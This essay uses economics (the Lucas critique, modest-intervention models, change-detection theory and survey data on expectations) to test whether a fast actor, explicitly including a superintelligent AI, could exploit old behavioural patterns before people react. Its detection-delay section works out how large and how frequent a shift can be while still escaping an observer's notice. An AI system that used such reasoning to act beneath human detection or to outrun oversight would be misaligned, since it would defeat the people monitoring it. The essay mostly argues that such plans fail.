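# Can a fast actor exploit old patterns of human behavior before expectations change?

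## Why models of behavior fail when expectations change, and how speed might prevent it

A behavioral model is a rule, fitted to past data, that predicts what people will do in given circumstances. Central banks use such models to estimate how many workers firms will hire after an interest rate cut, and shops use them to estimate how many customers a discount will bring in. But people act partly on what they expect governments, employers and rivals to do, and the data only record how they behaved under the expectations they held at the time. If a powerful actor drops its old habits, people sooner or later expect something different of it and change their own behavior, so a model fitted to their old behavior makes wrong predictions.

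Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). A regime is the pattern of conduct that people have learned to expect from a government or other actor, and a relationship estimated under one regime need not hold under another. An obvious reply, the speed argument, is that learning takes time, so an actor who moves fast enough might use the old model to get what it wants before anyone's expectations have caught up.

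### Inflation, unemployment and surprise

The standard example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in which years of high inflation tend to be years of low unemployment. It is named after A. W. Phillips, who in 1958 published a study of British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957. Two years later, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented the curve as a menu of choices for governments, which could accept a little more inflation in exchange for a little less unemployment. They warned that the menu might shift as expectations changed, but most readers remembered only the tradeoff, as Mankiw and Reis (2018) recount in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*.

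*The Role of Monetary Policy* (Friedman, 1968) explained why the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last. Suppose prices have been stable for years and everyone expects them to stay that way. The central bank then lets the money supply grow faster. Spending rises, and firms can raise their prices before they have to raise wages. Labor becomes cheap relative to the goods it produces, so firms want to hire more. Workers who still judge wage offers by last year's prices think the offers are good and accept them, so employment rises. Then workers find that everything they buy costs more and ask for higher wages, and the extra hiring stops being profitable. Unemployment drifts back to what Friedman called its natural rate, roughly the level the labor market settles at when people correctly anticipate inflation.

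On this account, inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected, so even high inflation has no effect on unemployment if everyone expects it. Friedman pointed to Brazil, where people had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75% a year. When the government brought inflation down to about 45%, unemployment jumped because people still expected the earlier rate. Wages rose more slowly than before, but still faster than prices.

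A simple rule for how people revise, which economists call adaptive expectations, makes the timing explicit:

new expectation = old expectation + λ × (actual inflation − old expectation)

λ (lambda) is the fraction of the last error that people correct, between 0 and 1. In an invented example, the natural rate of unemployment is 5%, each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, people start out expecting no inflation, and λ is one half. The central bank raises inflation to 4% and holds it there. An economist with data from earlier years, when expected inflation was zero and actual inflation varied around it, would have fitted the line "unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × inflation" and predicted 3% unemployment for every year to come.

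| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Surprise | Actual unemployment | Old model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4% | 4 points | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 4% | 1 point | 4.5% | 3% |

The old model is exactly right in the first year, one point off in the second and one and a half points off in the third. Eventually it is off by two points, the entire promised gain. After n revisions the remaining surprise is 4 × (1 − λ)ⁿ points, so λ determines how quickly it shrinks. The surprise halves every year if λ is one half, but takes between six and seven years to halve if λ is one tenth. Friedman's personal judgment, based on the historical record, was that the initial effects of unexpected inflation last two to five years and full adjustment takes a couple of decades.

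To hold unemployment at 3%, a central bank would need inflation to exceed expectations by four points every year, which would mean inflation of 4%, then 6%, then 8%. Under the adaptive rule, people would underestimate inflation by the same four points every year, forever. That is hard to believe, which is one reason economists turned to a stricter standard, the economist John Muth's idea of rational expectations. Under this standard, people's subjective probabilities match the true ones, so expected inflation equals the average inflation that the bank's actual policy will produce, given everything people know beforehand. If the switch to 4% is public and people believe it, they expect 4% in year one, and unemployment stays at 5% except when inflation randomly departs from 4%.

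Real people seem to lie somewhere in between. Mankiw and Reis think Friedman's address reads most naturally as a story of adaptive expectations. Researchers put rational expectations at the center of the field in the 1970s. They have since moved toward models in which people look at the data infrequently, pay limited attention, or learn by statistical rules of thumb, though no single model has replaced rational expectations. Even Lucas wrote that if a government changes policy through a series of unannounced decisions, people will find out only gradually, and may at first notice little more than extra noise.

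Surprises also weaken with repeated use. Lucas imagined a seller who sees the price in his own market rise but can't tell whether customers want more of his product, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices are rising, which is not. He therefore responds to only a fraction of the unexpected rise, τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, he attributes half of the rise to demand for his product. If unpredictable central bank policy triples σ², he attributes only a quarter to demand, and the same surprise has half its former effect on output.

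### From one curve to models in general

The argument applies well beyond inflation. An economic model consists of decision rules, such as how households spend and how firms invest. The best rule for a household or a firm depends on the events it has to forecast. Lucas reasoned that if the pattern of those events changes, the rules change, and so does the model.

Lucas showed how much firms' expectations could change the effect of a policy, using the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated the effect of such credits as if firms expected each one to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to lapse has a reason to buy now. Under Lucas's assumptions, a credit that the government offers often and always withdraws quickly raises firms' desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. The ratio was about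 4.5 for a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, though he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower it somewhat.

Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept correcting them. When an equation had been wrong in the same direction for a while, they shifted it by the average of the recent errors. He thought his critique mattered only occasionally for such short-term forecasting. The speed argument stretches that concession to cover someone who intervenes in the economy. The forecasters were only observing it. Someone who plans to break a pattern needs to predict what people will do after the break, even if only for a week, and Lucas thought the models worthless for that.

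### The speed argument in four premises

The question matters for AI because people dispute whether a far more capable system could suddenly take control of society. In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), a review of a book that predicts superintelligent AI will cause human extinction, Neil Chilson objected that even a superintelligence could not accurately predict how societies and markets react to interventions. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, that large numbers of interacting agents make the world chaotic, so AI's advantage lies in short-term tasks and shrinks over long horizons. A defender of the takeover scenario can answer both objections by making the plan short. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* raises the related possibility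 that change may come too fast for people to notice problems and respond, but it is about human control, not the accuracy of models of human behavior.

Reconstructed from these pieces, the speed argument has four premises:

1. The model predicts people's behavior well as long as their expectations stay as they are.
2. People need a time T, the response window, before they behave differently because of the actor's first move.
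3. The actor finishes in a time S, and S is shorter than T.
4. What the actor has gained survives once people do change their behavior.

If all four conditions hold, the actor can plan with the old model and keep what it gains. A central bank that cared only about unemployment in year one of the table would meet the first three.

The first premise can fail even if nobody's expectations change. The fitted line in the example rests on years in which inflation stayed within a few points of zero. If the bank somehow produced 12% inflation at once, while everybody still expected none, the line would predict an unemployment rate of minus 1%. The Lucas critique doesn't explain this failure, which occurs because the action lies outside the data. The earlier years hold almost no information about what would happen to employment. Lucas touched on the same difficulty when he discussed an American investment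 tax credit of 1962. To assess it accurately, one would have to work out what rule firms thought the government was following, which was difficult or perhaps impossible because the policy was new. Moving faster doesn't help, because an unprecedented action is outside the data from the start.

Panic raises a related problem, because the speed argument is about people who gradually revise their expectations and is little help with sudden reactions. A worker who slowly discovers that prices keep climbing changes the rule by which he will answer the next wage offer. People who run for the exits when they smell smoke are reacting in a way they were disposed to all along. Their reaction starts within seconds, far inside any window calculated from how fast people revise their beliefs. A model may predict the rush quite well if the data contain plenty of similar alarms, in which case the first premise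 still holds, but without any such alarms in the data the actor is guessing.

### What the response window consists of

Even when people revise their expectations slowly, T is the sum of several delays. People have to notice that something has changed, then conclude that the change is a new pattern rather than a fluke. Often they also have to act together, because one person's change of behavior achieves little, or harms that person too much, unless others change too. In the inflation example, a worker first sees the grocery bill rise, then decides that prices will keep rising, and gets a higher wage only when the contract comes up for renewal and colleagues press for the same. Friedman stressed that firms and workers had set prices and wages in advance on the old assumption, so even a well-informed worker could be stuck with the old wage for a while.

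How quickly people notice depends on how often they look and how far the first move stands out from ordinary fluctuation. How quickly they revise their expectations depends on something like λ, and how quickly they act together depends on contracts, organization and what each person believes the others will do. The newer theories of expectations that Mankiw and Reis describe, in which people are inattentive and learn slowly, deal mostly with noticing and revising rather than joint action. T also differs from person to person. A bond trader may react to a central bank within minutes, while a pensioner may take years. The T that matters to the actor is that of whoever can stop it.

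Expectations can also change immediately, leaving a fast actor no time to exploit the old pattern. Lucas gave the example of an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. Households know that the tax will lapse, so they keep spending close to what they did before, even though their after-tax income has fallen, and the share of that income they spend jumps at once. Because they learn of the change from the announcement, they can revise their expectations without having to detect it themselves or wait for others to react.

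Shortening S usually takes a bigger move, which is more likely to fall outside the data and probably shortens T as well. Friedman qualified his estimate of two to five years by adding that adjustment goes much faster when the change in inflation is large, as it had been in South America. A small move may leave beliefs unchanged (economists have a formal account of such modest interventions), but it will tend to bring a small gain. Secrecy gains the actor time, but the actor can't work out how much. Lucas argued that if policy follows no announced pattern, the eventual shift in people's behavior will be unsystematic and impossible to predict from past data.

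The race between S and T has a military version. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, or OODA. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) describes being inside an adversary's loop as acting on current data while the adversary is still on the previous round. It also warns that faster loops leave less time for checking. This is a problem for the speed argument, because an actor in a hurry has fewer chances to find out whether people are still behaving as the model predicts.

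### Whether the gain lasts

Lucas had already encountered a version of the speed argument among economic advisers, who hoped that behavior would shift slowly enough for the models to stay roughly right for a few quarters. He called this hope "both false and misleading". It was false because behavior can jump at once, as in cases like the surcharge. It was misleading because even slow changes in behavior have consequences, which advisers ignored when they looked only a few quarters ahead. Forecasts based on the Phillips curves of the time were roughly right about the first phase of the inflation then under way, but they missed the later worsening of the trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

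How much this second complaint matters depends on the actor's goal. Jobs that exist only because workers misjudged prices disappear when the workers stop misjudging them. But a government that owes a fixed sum can keep its gain. If it repays in year one, after inflation has run four percentage points higher than expected, its lenders get back money that buys about 4% less than they had counted on. They can charge more for the next loan, but changing their expectations won't recover the loss on this one.

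## Mathematical models: when an intervention escapes notice

A government that wants inflation to shrink its debt needs lenders to keep expecting low inflation until it has repaid them. How long they do so depends on what they can see and what they infer from it. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) modeled that inference to find out when a central bank can trust forecasts fitted to its own past conduct, given that people may come to suspect that its conduct has changed. They called an intervention modest if it does not significantly shift people's beliefs about which policy regime is in force. Their results give some support to the idea that a fast actor can exploit old expectations, but mainly when its deviations are small or brief.

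### A public that has to infer the regime

The central bank in the model controls the growth of the money supply and follows one of two rules. Money grows by about 3% a year on average in the low-growth regime and by about 13% in the high-growth regime. Each month's growth depends on the previous month's growth and a random shock:

low-growth regime: growth = 0.0005 + 0.800 × last month's growth + 0.0015 × shock

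high-growth regime: growth = 0.0007 + 0.932 × last month's growth + 0.0015 × shock

The shock has a standard deviation of 1, so it lies between −1 and 1 in about two months out of three. The bank occasionally switches regimes at random. The low-growth regime lasts 30 years on average and the high-growth regime 10 years. People know both rules and the odds of a switch, and they see the money growth figures, but they never see which regime is in force.

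They work it out using Bayes' rule. Each month they start with a probability for each regime and adjust it for the small chance that the bank has just switched. They then multiply each probability by how likely that regime was to produce the latest figure, and rescale the two results so they add up to one. One slightly odd figure barely changes a firm belief, but the effects of several in the same direction compound.

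Beliefs affect the economy because firms look ahead when they set prices. In the version that Leeper and Zha simulated, this month's price level is 90% last month's price level and 10% a weighted average of the money supply that firms expect from this month on (all in logarithms). Output is high when the money supply is high relative to prices. If firms conclude that the bank has moved to high money growth, they raise prices before most of the extra money has arrived, which reduces the gain in output.

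Leeper and Zha split the result of an intervention into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + expectations-formation effect

The direct effect of an intervention is what happens if everyone stays convinced that the old regime is in force. An economist with a model fitted to the old regime would forecast exactly this effect. The expectations-formation effect is the change that occurs because people revise their beliefs about the regime. The Lucas critique concerns this second effect, and the old model forecasts well when it is small.

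An economist who has only the old model can't calculate the expectations-formation effect, because that model has a single regime. Leeper and Zha offered a rough substitute, the modesty statistic. It is the direct effect after a given number of months divided by the standard deviation of such effects, meaning the size they typically reach through random shocks alone. A value near or beyond ±2 means that the old regime would rarely produce such an effect by chance, so people have reason to doubt that it is still in force. Leeper and Zha's 2002 working paper, *Modest Policy Interventions*, set the limit at exactly two standard deviations. The published article requires only that the statistic not be close to two.

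### A slow push and a short burst

The article's most useful comparison is between two interventions of the same total size, 32 standard deviations. In the slow push, the bank adds a shock of two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for 48 months. In the short burst, it adds eight standard deviations a month for four months.

No single month of the slow push looks strange, but the evidence builds up. After about a year, the push holds money growth near 0.75% a month, where the low-growth rule above would have predicted 0.65% and the high-growth rule 0.77%. Each new figure is about 24% more likely under high growth than under low growth, and twelve such figures together are about 13 times more likely. People start out 98% sure that the low-growth regime is in force, but by month 48 they give it a probability of 4%. By then the change in beliefs has lowered output by nearly 4%, which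 cancels the whole gain that the old model would have forecast.

People notice the short burst. If money growth starts from its low-growth average, its first-month level is eight standard deviations above what the low-growth rule predicts and more than seven above what the high-growth rule predicts. Neither regime explains it, but high growth fits less badly, so people quickly become almost certain that they are in the high-growth regime. When the shocks stop, money growth falls back at the pace the low-growth rule implies, and people return to their old belief.

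The table gives the effects after 48 months, in standard deviations of the direct effect. The last four rows are variations on the two interventions.

| Intervention | Output: direct effect | Output: expectations-formation effect | Prices: direct effect | Prices: expectations-formation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow push | 3.45 | −3.50 | 4.53 | 0.86 |
| Short burst | 0.22 | −0.17 | 5.34 | 0.04 |
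| Slow push at half strength | 1.61 | −0.63 | 2.07 | 0.16 |
| Slow push, high-growth regime lasts only a year on average | 3.45 | −1.20 | 4.53 | 0.30 |
| Slow push, similar regimes | 3.32 | −0.06 | 4.54 | 0.02 |
| Short burst, similar regimes | 0.19 | −0.05 | 5.55 | 0.01 |

The slow push reaches such high values because its deliberate shocks accumulate, while random shocks partly cancel one another. Over 48 months, random shocks typically add up to about seven standard deviations (the square root of 48), while the push adds up to 32. That is 4.6 times the typical sum, close to the table's value of 4.53 for prices.

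After four years, the old model's forecast for the short burst is nearly right. This is a weak success for output, because the boost has faded by then. Prices are a better test because they stay far above where they would have been without the burst, and the old model predicts the size of the rise almost exactly. If a government repaid a fixed debt at that point, higher prices would have reduced the debt's real value by about as much as the old model predicted.

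The same forecast is poor in the first few months. The change in beliefs raises the price level about as much as the direct effect does, so the old model predicts only about half of the early rise in prices. It also overstates the early gain in output. This is a problem for the speed argument, which depends on the model being accurate while the actor is acting. Leeper and Zha suggested that policymakers who care about very short horizons give the model less weight in such a case, and that those looking two or more years ahead can mostly rely on it.

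The modesty statistic can give false warnings. It rates the burst's effect on prices as highly immodest, at 5.34, although changed beliefs contributed almost nothing to that effect by month 48. Leeper and Zha accept such warnings and treat a high value as a sign that the old model may fail. The statistic can also miss a real change in beliefs if people were already unsure about the regime, since a small intervention may then be enough to change their beliefs.

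### When the other regime is short-lived or similar

The old model still forecasts output fairly well when the slow push is at half strength. Halving the push shrinks the expectations-formation effect on output from −3.50 to −0.63 standard deviations, which reduces the resulting forecast error by more than four-fifths. After four years, the full push yields no net gain in output, although the old model predicts one, while the half-strength push yields a gain of about one standard deviation.

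The result also depends on how long people expect a new regime to last. Leeper and Zha repeated the full push with a high-growth regime that lasts one year on average instead of ten. Four years of elevated money growth would be very long for such a regime, so people are slower to believe that the regime has changed. The probability they assign to the low-growth regime falls only to 38%, and the expectations-formation effect on output is about a third as large as before.

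In another variation, Leeper and Zha made the two regimes resemble different periods of American monetary history, with average money growth of 6.4% and 9.4% a year. The slow push now raises prices by 19% and output by 4% above their baselines, and people's beliefs hardly change. The high-growth regime in this version is noisier, and its growth rates return to their average faster, so a long, steady run of high money growth looks more like an unusual stretch of the old regime than like the new one. The short burst does change beliefs, but this has little effect, because people who expect 9.4% growth behave much like people who expect 6.4%. The old model still forecasts well, even though output rises by more than 10% in the short run.

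This is the most favorable case for an actor who wants to use an old model, partly because the public considers only two possibilities, and neither is that the bank is adding two-thirds of a standard deviation every month. Someone who considered that hypothesis would find plenty of support for it in four years of data. People in the model also learn about the regime from money growth alone, whereas a real public could also learn from a 19% rise in prices.

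### Why the burst doesn't rescue a permanent change

The short burst is the fastest intervention in the article, but it doesn't finish within the response window. People notice it almost at once and spend most of the four months convinced that the regime has changed. The old model works again later because the bank stops intervening and people return to their earlier expectations.

An actor who wants a lasting change can't rely on this. If the bank kept up the burst, money growth would never fall back and people would have no reason to return to their old belief. Anyone who seizes something and means to hold it has the same problem, because holding it gives people continuing evidence of a new regime. Even an actor who stops needs people to believe that the return to normal is real. In Leeper and Zha's model, the public believes this because it treats the bank's shocks as random and never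 considers whether someone chose them. A public that suspected a plan might stay wary long after the figures had returned to normal.

People in this model also can't stop the bank; they can only set their prices. In a conflict, people who were nearly certain for four months that the other side had changed its conduct would have a good deal of time to resist.

### Modest interventions by real central banks

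Leeper and Zha also applied their test to a forecasting model of the American economy, fitted to monthly data from 1959 to 1998. One of their examples shows that leaving interest rates unchanged can be a drastic intervention. In September 1990 the Federal Reserve's interest rate was 8.20%. Holding it there for four years would have required a growing series of surprises, because the Fed normally adjusts its rate as the economy changes. The modesty statistics were −7.09 for output, −4.51 for prices and 6.69 for unemployment, all far above two in absolute value.

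A short tightening counted as modest. If the Fed had raised the rate to 8.70% in October 1990 and 8.95% from November to January, none of the three statistics would have exceeded 1.5 in size. Compared with the path the Fed actually took, the tightening still raised the forecast probability of a shrinking economy in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the probability that inflation would stay below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%. So a brief and fairly ordinary move can matter a lot without giving people much reason to think the regime has changed. However, the test compares forecast effects with past variation, and Leeper and Zha had no direct measure of what people believed in 1990.

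People can take a while to notice even a permanent policy change if its effects are small. Sims and Zha, in *Does monetary policy generate recessions?*, simulated new policy rules on the assumption that people would read each departure from the old rule as a random deviation. They thought this assumption would be accurate at first but less so the longer the new policy lasted. One of their rules held the money supply fixed when other parts of the economy changed. Its effects were so mild that they expected the public to take a long time to learn of the change. Under another rule, the central bank never moved its interest rate. That simulation produced explosive inflation, which people would soon recognize as more than a random deviation.

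Economists still accept roughly the same limit. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (October 2026), Kitagawa and Martinalli discuss forecasts in which a central bank surprises the public period after period while the public keeps expecting the old rule. They consider such forecasts sensible for modest interventions over short horizons. With larger or longer interventions, people would eventually learn that the surprises follow a pattern.

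Kitagawa and Martinalli's own application shows how easily a planner can overstep this limit. They calculated which interest rates from early 2006 onward would best have kept American inflation at 2% and output near its normal level, using data up to the end of 2005. The actual rate at that point was 3.98%. When they treated their estimated model as exactly true, the best path jumped to 15.2% in the second quarter, fell, and then climbed to 16.2% in the seventh. The calculation exploited every effect of interest rates that the estimates suggested, however imprecise the estimates were. When they averaged over many plausible versions of the model, the path became smoother and more moderate, but it still required large, repeated surprises. They doubt that the public would keep being surprised, and they add that surprises that large may lie outside anything in the data.

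This is a problem for any actor who optimizes against a model of past behavior. The moves that score best in the model tend to be extreme, and the model is least reliable for extreme moves, which people are also most likely to notice. Kitagawa and Martinalli were able to make their path less extreme by adding a penalty for abrupt changes in the interest rate, which brought it closer to what the Fed actually did.

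A central bank can avoid a string of surprises by announcing its plans at the start, but the same limit applies to announcements. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, examined promises to keep interest rates low, which standard models predict will have enormous effects. In one calculation he cites, cutting the rate by 4% for eight quarters immediately raises annual inflation by around 50%. Harrison found that many of the experiments with implausibly large effects fail the modesty test. When he restricted the promises to modest ones, the predicted effects became much smaller and more believable.

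### How many observations does it take to notice?

In Leeper and Zha's model, the public compares two rules for the money supply. Statisticians have studied the more general problem of noticing a change as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) surveys the theory, which engineers use to monitor machines and medical researchers apply to biological signals. The theory gives a simple estimate of the detection delay, which is the number of observations needed to conclude that a pattern has changed.

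Suppose an observer sees a series of normally distributed numbers with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Then an actor shifts the average to D. For each new number x, the observer divides the likelihood of x under the new average by its likelihood under the old one. The logarithm of that ratio is D × x − D²/2. Before the shift, this logarithm averages −D²/2, so the evidence tends to point away from a change. After the shift, x averages D, so each observation adds an average of D²/2 to the evidence for a change.

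The standard procedure, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up these scores and resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. The observer raises the alarm once the total reaches ln(A), where A is the evidence threshold. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states that false alarms under this rule are at least A observations apart on average. With A = 1,000 and monthly data, the average gap is at least about 83 years. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) states that no procedure with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay.

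The delay is then roughly the evidence required divided by the evidence that arrives with each observation:

detection delay ≈ ln(A) ÷ (D²/2) = 2 ln(A) / D²

The delay can't be less than one observation, because the observer has to see something first. The formula is an approximation for high thresholds and is crude when the delay is only an observation or two. The table applies the formula with A = 1,000. The total deviation is the shift multiplied by the delay, which is how far the actor has moved things by the time the observer notices. These numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real public.

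| Shift D (standard deviations) | 2 ln(A)/D² | Detection delay (observations) | Total deviation by detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 27.6 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1 | 8 |

Medium-sized shifts achieve the least before they are detected. Doubling a small shift cuts the delay to a quarter, so the actor achieves only half as much before detection. The total keeps falling until the shift reaches about 3.7 standard deviations, which is large enough to detect from a single observation. Beyond that point, a larger shift is detected no sooner, so the total starts to rise again. A one-time shift of eight standard deviations achieves more than a steady shift of two or four, but less than a steady shift of one. A one-time shift would have to be almost 28 standard deviations to match what a steady shift of one-half achieves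 over 55 observations.

*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) reaches the same qualitative conclusion, that the delay is long for faint changes and short for others. The formula also fits Leeper and Zha's simulations reasonably well, although their public looks for a different kind of change. It gives a delay of 31 months for a steady shift of two-thirds of a standard deviation, so people would notice the slow push well before month 48. At half that strength, the delay is 124 months, so a four-year push would probably end before anyone was sure of it.

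Raising or lowering the threshold A changes the detection time much less than it changes the limit on false alarms. An observer who sets A at 100 instead of 1,000 accepts false alarms up to ten times as often but detects a change only a third sooner.

### What speed adds

The table measures delay in observations, so the time this represents depends on how often people look. Suppose an observer checks a figure once a day and sees only the day's total. An actor who can make one unit-sized move a day gains 13.8 units before detection, in about two weeks. An actor who can make 20 such moves between two checks gains more, 20 units, before the observer has seen any of them. With only eight moves between checks, the faster actor would finish sooner but gain less than the slow one.

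If the observer records every move separately, speed helps much less. Over N observations, the largest steady shift that on average goes undetected until the end is the square root of 13.8/N. The total deviation is then the square root of 13.8 × N, or about 37 units for 100 moves and 370 for 10,000. An actor who makes a hundred times as many moves in a day therefore achieves ten times the total deviation, provided that the noise in each observation is independent.

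An actor can escape notice through small shifts or through one large change between two observations, and the two methods place different demands on the behavioral model. Small shifts require patience but stay within the range of past data. A large change requires speed, and at eight standard deviations it lies far outside anything random variation would have produced in the data. The formula covers only the time people need to notice a change, so the full response window is longer.

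Watching more independent signals shortens the delay because their evidence adds up. An observer who watches ten independent figures, each shifted by half a standard deviation, would need between five and six observations, compared with 55 for someone watching one figure. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to detecting when a language model begins to make things up. The detector follows 33 features of the model's output, which together supply about seven times as much evidence per token (a word or piece of a word) as a shift of one standard deviation does in the table. With a threshold of 100, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens.

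All of these figures assume an observer who knows both patterns in advance and only has to detect the switch, but people facing something new don't know what pattern to look for. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) mentions some methods for this situation, such as repeatedly fitting the best available description of the new pattern to the data, or averaging over many candidates. Observers using these methods may take longer because they have to learn the new pattern while testing for it, and surveys suggest that real people absorb even ordinary news slowly. But rejecting the old pattern is easier than identifying the new one. Leeper and Zha note that if their public had a third regime in mind that matched the short burst, it would switch to that one. They add that where beliefs go after people stop believing in the old regime matters little for their argument.

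## Surveys of expectations: how slowly people revise, and when they speed up

Real people, unlike the ideal observer in detection theory, don't weigh every figure as it arrives. Surveys that collect forecasts at regular intervals give some idea of how long people take to revise their expectations after news, and at first sight the delays look long enough for a fast actor to exploit.

### A test for forecasts that move too little

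Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced what became the standard test in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). They took average inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists, and fitted a line to them:

average forecast error = a + b × average forecast revision

The error is actual inflation minus the forecast. The revision is how much the forecast for the same future period has changed since the previous quarter. If forecasters make full use of the news, their revisions don't predict their later errors, and b is zero. If b is positive, inflation tends to exceed the average forecast after forecasters raise it, which means they raised it too little. A negative b means they revised too much.

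Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that when the average forecast of inflation over the coming year rose by one percentage point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by about 1.19 points. Economists call this gradual adjustment to news "information rigidity."

The sticky-information model, which Mankiw and Reis published in 2002, turns the slope into a number of people. Suppose that each quarter a random share s of forecasters don't update at all, while the rest take in all the news and switch to the best available forecast. Then:

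average forecast = (1 − s) × best forecast + s × last quarter's average forecast

Rearranging gives the gap that remains after the revision:

best forecast − average forecast = s/(1 − s) × average forecast revision

The errors of the best forecast are unpredictable, so the slope b equals s/(1 − s), which means s equals b/(1 + b). With b at 1.19, s is 0.54. If news justifies raising a forecast from 2% to 4%, 46% of forecasters move to 4% in the first quarter and the rest stay at 2%. The average forecast rises by 0.91 percentage points and is still 1.09 points too low, a gap 1.19 times the revision.

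After one quarter, 54% of forecasters still hold their old information. The share falls to just under 30% after two quarters and about 9% after four. On average, forecasters update every six to seven months.

In this model, the average changes slowly because it combines people who have learned nothing new with people who are fully up to date. After one quarter, nearly half are fully up to date. An actor who needs only a week therefore can't rely on the slow average if those are the people who can stop it.

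A noisy-information model, in which everyone follows the economy constantly but observes it imprecisely, produces the same slope. Each person revises their forecast only part of the way toward what the news would justify. If that fraction is G, the slope is (1 − G)/G, so an estimate of 1.19 implies that G is about 0.46. The average forecast behaves identically in the two models, but in this one nobody is fully informed after a quarter and everyone has become somewhat suspicious.

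### Individuals are not slow in the way the average is

Data on individual forecasters can test both the sticky-information and noisy-information models. In the sticky-information model, people who update at all do so completely, and in the noisy-information model, they give each noisy signal its proper weight. In both models, a person's revisions shouldn't predict that person's later errors.

In *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, Fuhrer (2019) rejected both models at the individual level. He found that forecasters adjust too gradually to news and stay too close to their own previous forecasts. The pattern appeared in every survey he studied and at every forecast horizon, for inflation, unemployment, interest rates and economic growth. On this evidence, individuals revise their forecasts more slowly than either model allows.

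Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), by contrast, report in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news, while the average forecast underreacts. These two findings are compatible. Suppose inflation is about to rise by two points, and each forecaster gets a private, unreliable hint of it. The hints deserve a weight of 0.3, but people give them 0.45. Everyone overreacts, yet the average forecast rises by only 0.9 points, because each forecaster sees only one hint, and it would take all the hints together to reveal the full rise.

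Some of the overreaction may have less to do with psychology than with making forecasts add up. Bürgi and Ortiz (2026), in *Overreaction through anchoring*, found that forecasters who change their prediction for one quarter partly offset the change in other quarters of the same calendar year. They suggest that forecasters do this to keep the quarters consistent with an annual figure.

How much people revise also depends on the kind of news. Broer and Kohlhas (2024), in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise too much overall, but both overreact and underreact to public information. In a study of stock analysts' revenue forecasts for American companies, Taipliadis (2024) argues that analysts give too much weight to private signals and too little to public ones. If this is true of people more widely, acting in secret is risky, because anyone who picks up a private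 clue may overreact to it.

### Forecasts that stand still and then jump

People may also change their minds well before they change their stated forecasts. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turén (2024) followed about 100 professional forecasters a year on Bloomberg's financial information service, where users can see one another's latest predictions. Each forecaster predicted American inflation for a calendar year and could revise the prediction every month. Between 2010 and 2019, only about 43% of forecasts changed in a given month. The average revision was about a quarter of a percentage point, which is large when inflation is low and stable.

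A new inflation figure came out every month, so lack of news doesn't explain the gaps. Forecasters revised even less often toward the end of the year, when they had the most information. Baley and Turén explain this with a model in which each revision carries a fixed penalty, perhaps damage to the forecaster's reputation for steadiness, and in which forecasters dislike straying far from the consensus. A forecaster in this model lets small changes of belief accumulate and revises once the published forecast is too far off. The model also reproduces the apparent overreaction of individuals, although everyone in it updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.

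If the explanation is right, an actor who watches stated forecasts to check whether anyone has noticed could see no change while beliefs are already shifting. The forecasts may then change suddenly, because one person's revision can give others a reason to revise. Forecasters are more likely to revise when they are far from the consensus, and their new forecasts tend to be closer to it.

Revisions became more frequent and more varied in 2008–09 and 2020–21, when monthly inflation was much more volatile. Baley and Turén simulated such a rise in volatility twice, once with forecasters who knew about it and once with forecasters who didn't and kept their usual rules for when to revise. Revisions increased in both simulations, but the one with uninformed forecasters came closer to the data. So people can speed up without changing their habits or noticing that times have changed, because bigger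 news makes revising worth the trouble for more of them.

### Attention roughly doubles when inflation passes 4%

Pfäuti (2023), in *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges*, measured how the speed at which people revise their expectations depends on inflation. He defines attention as the fraction of a forecast error that people correct, much like λ in the adaptive expectations rule.

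The 2024 version of Pfäuti's paper uses the University of Michigan's survey of American households from January 1978 to May 2024. To look for a threshold, he split the months by whether the previous month's inflation was above or below a candidate rate, then fitted a separate updating rule to each group. He repeated this for all possible thresholds and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, which was an annualized inflation rate of 3.91%. Attention was 0.18 below this threshold and 0.35 above it, although the method did not require it to be higher above the threshold.

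The result holds up reasonably well with other data:

| Data | Threshold | Attention below | Attention above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households, average forecast | 3.91% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Households, median forecast | 4.44% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Households, quarterly data from 1960 | 3.21% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
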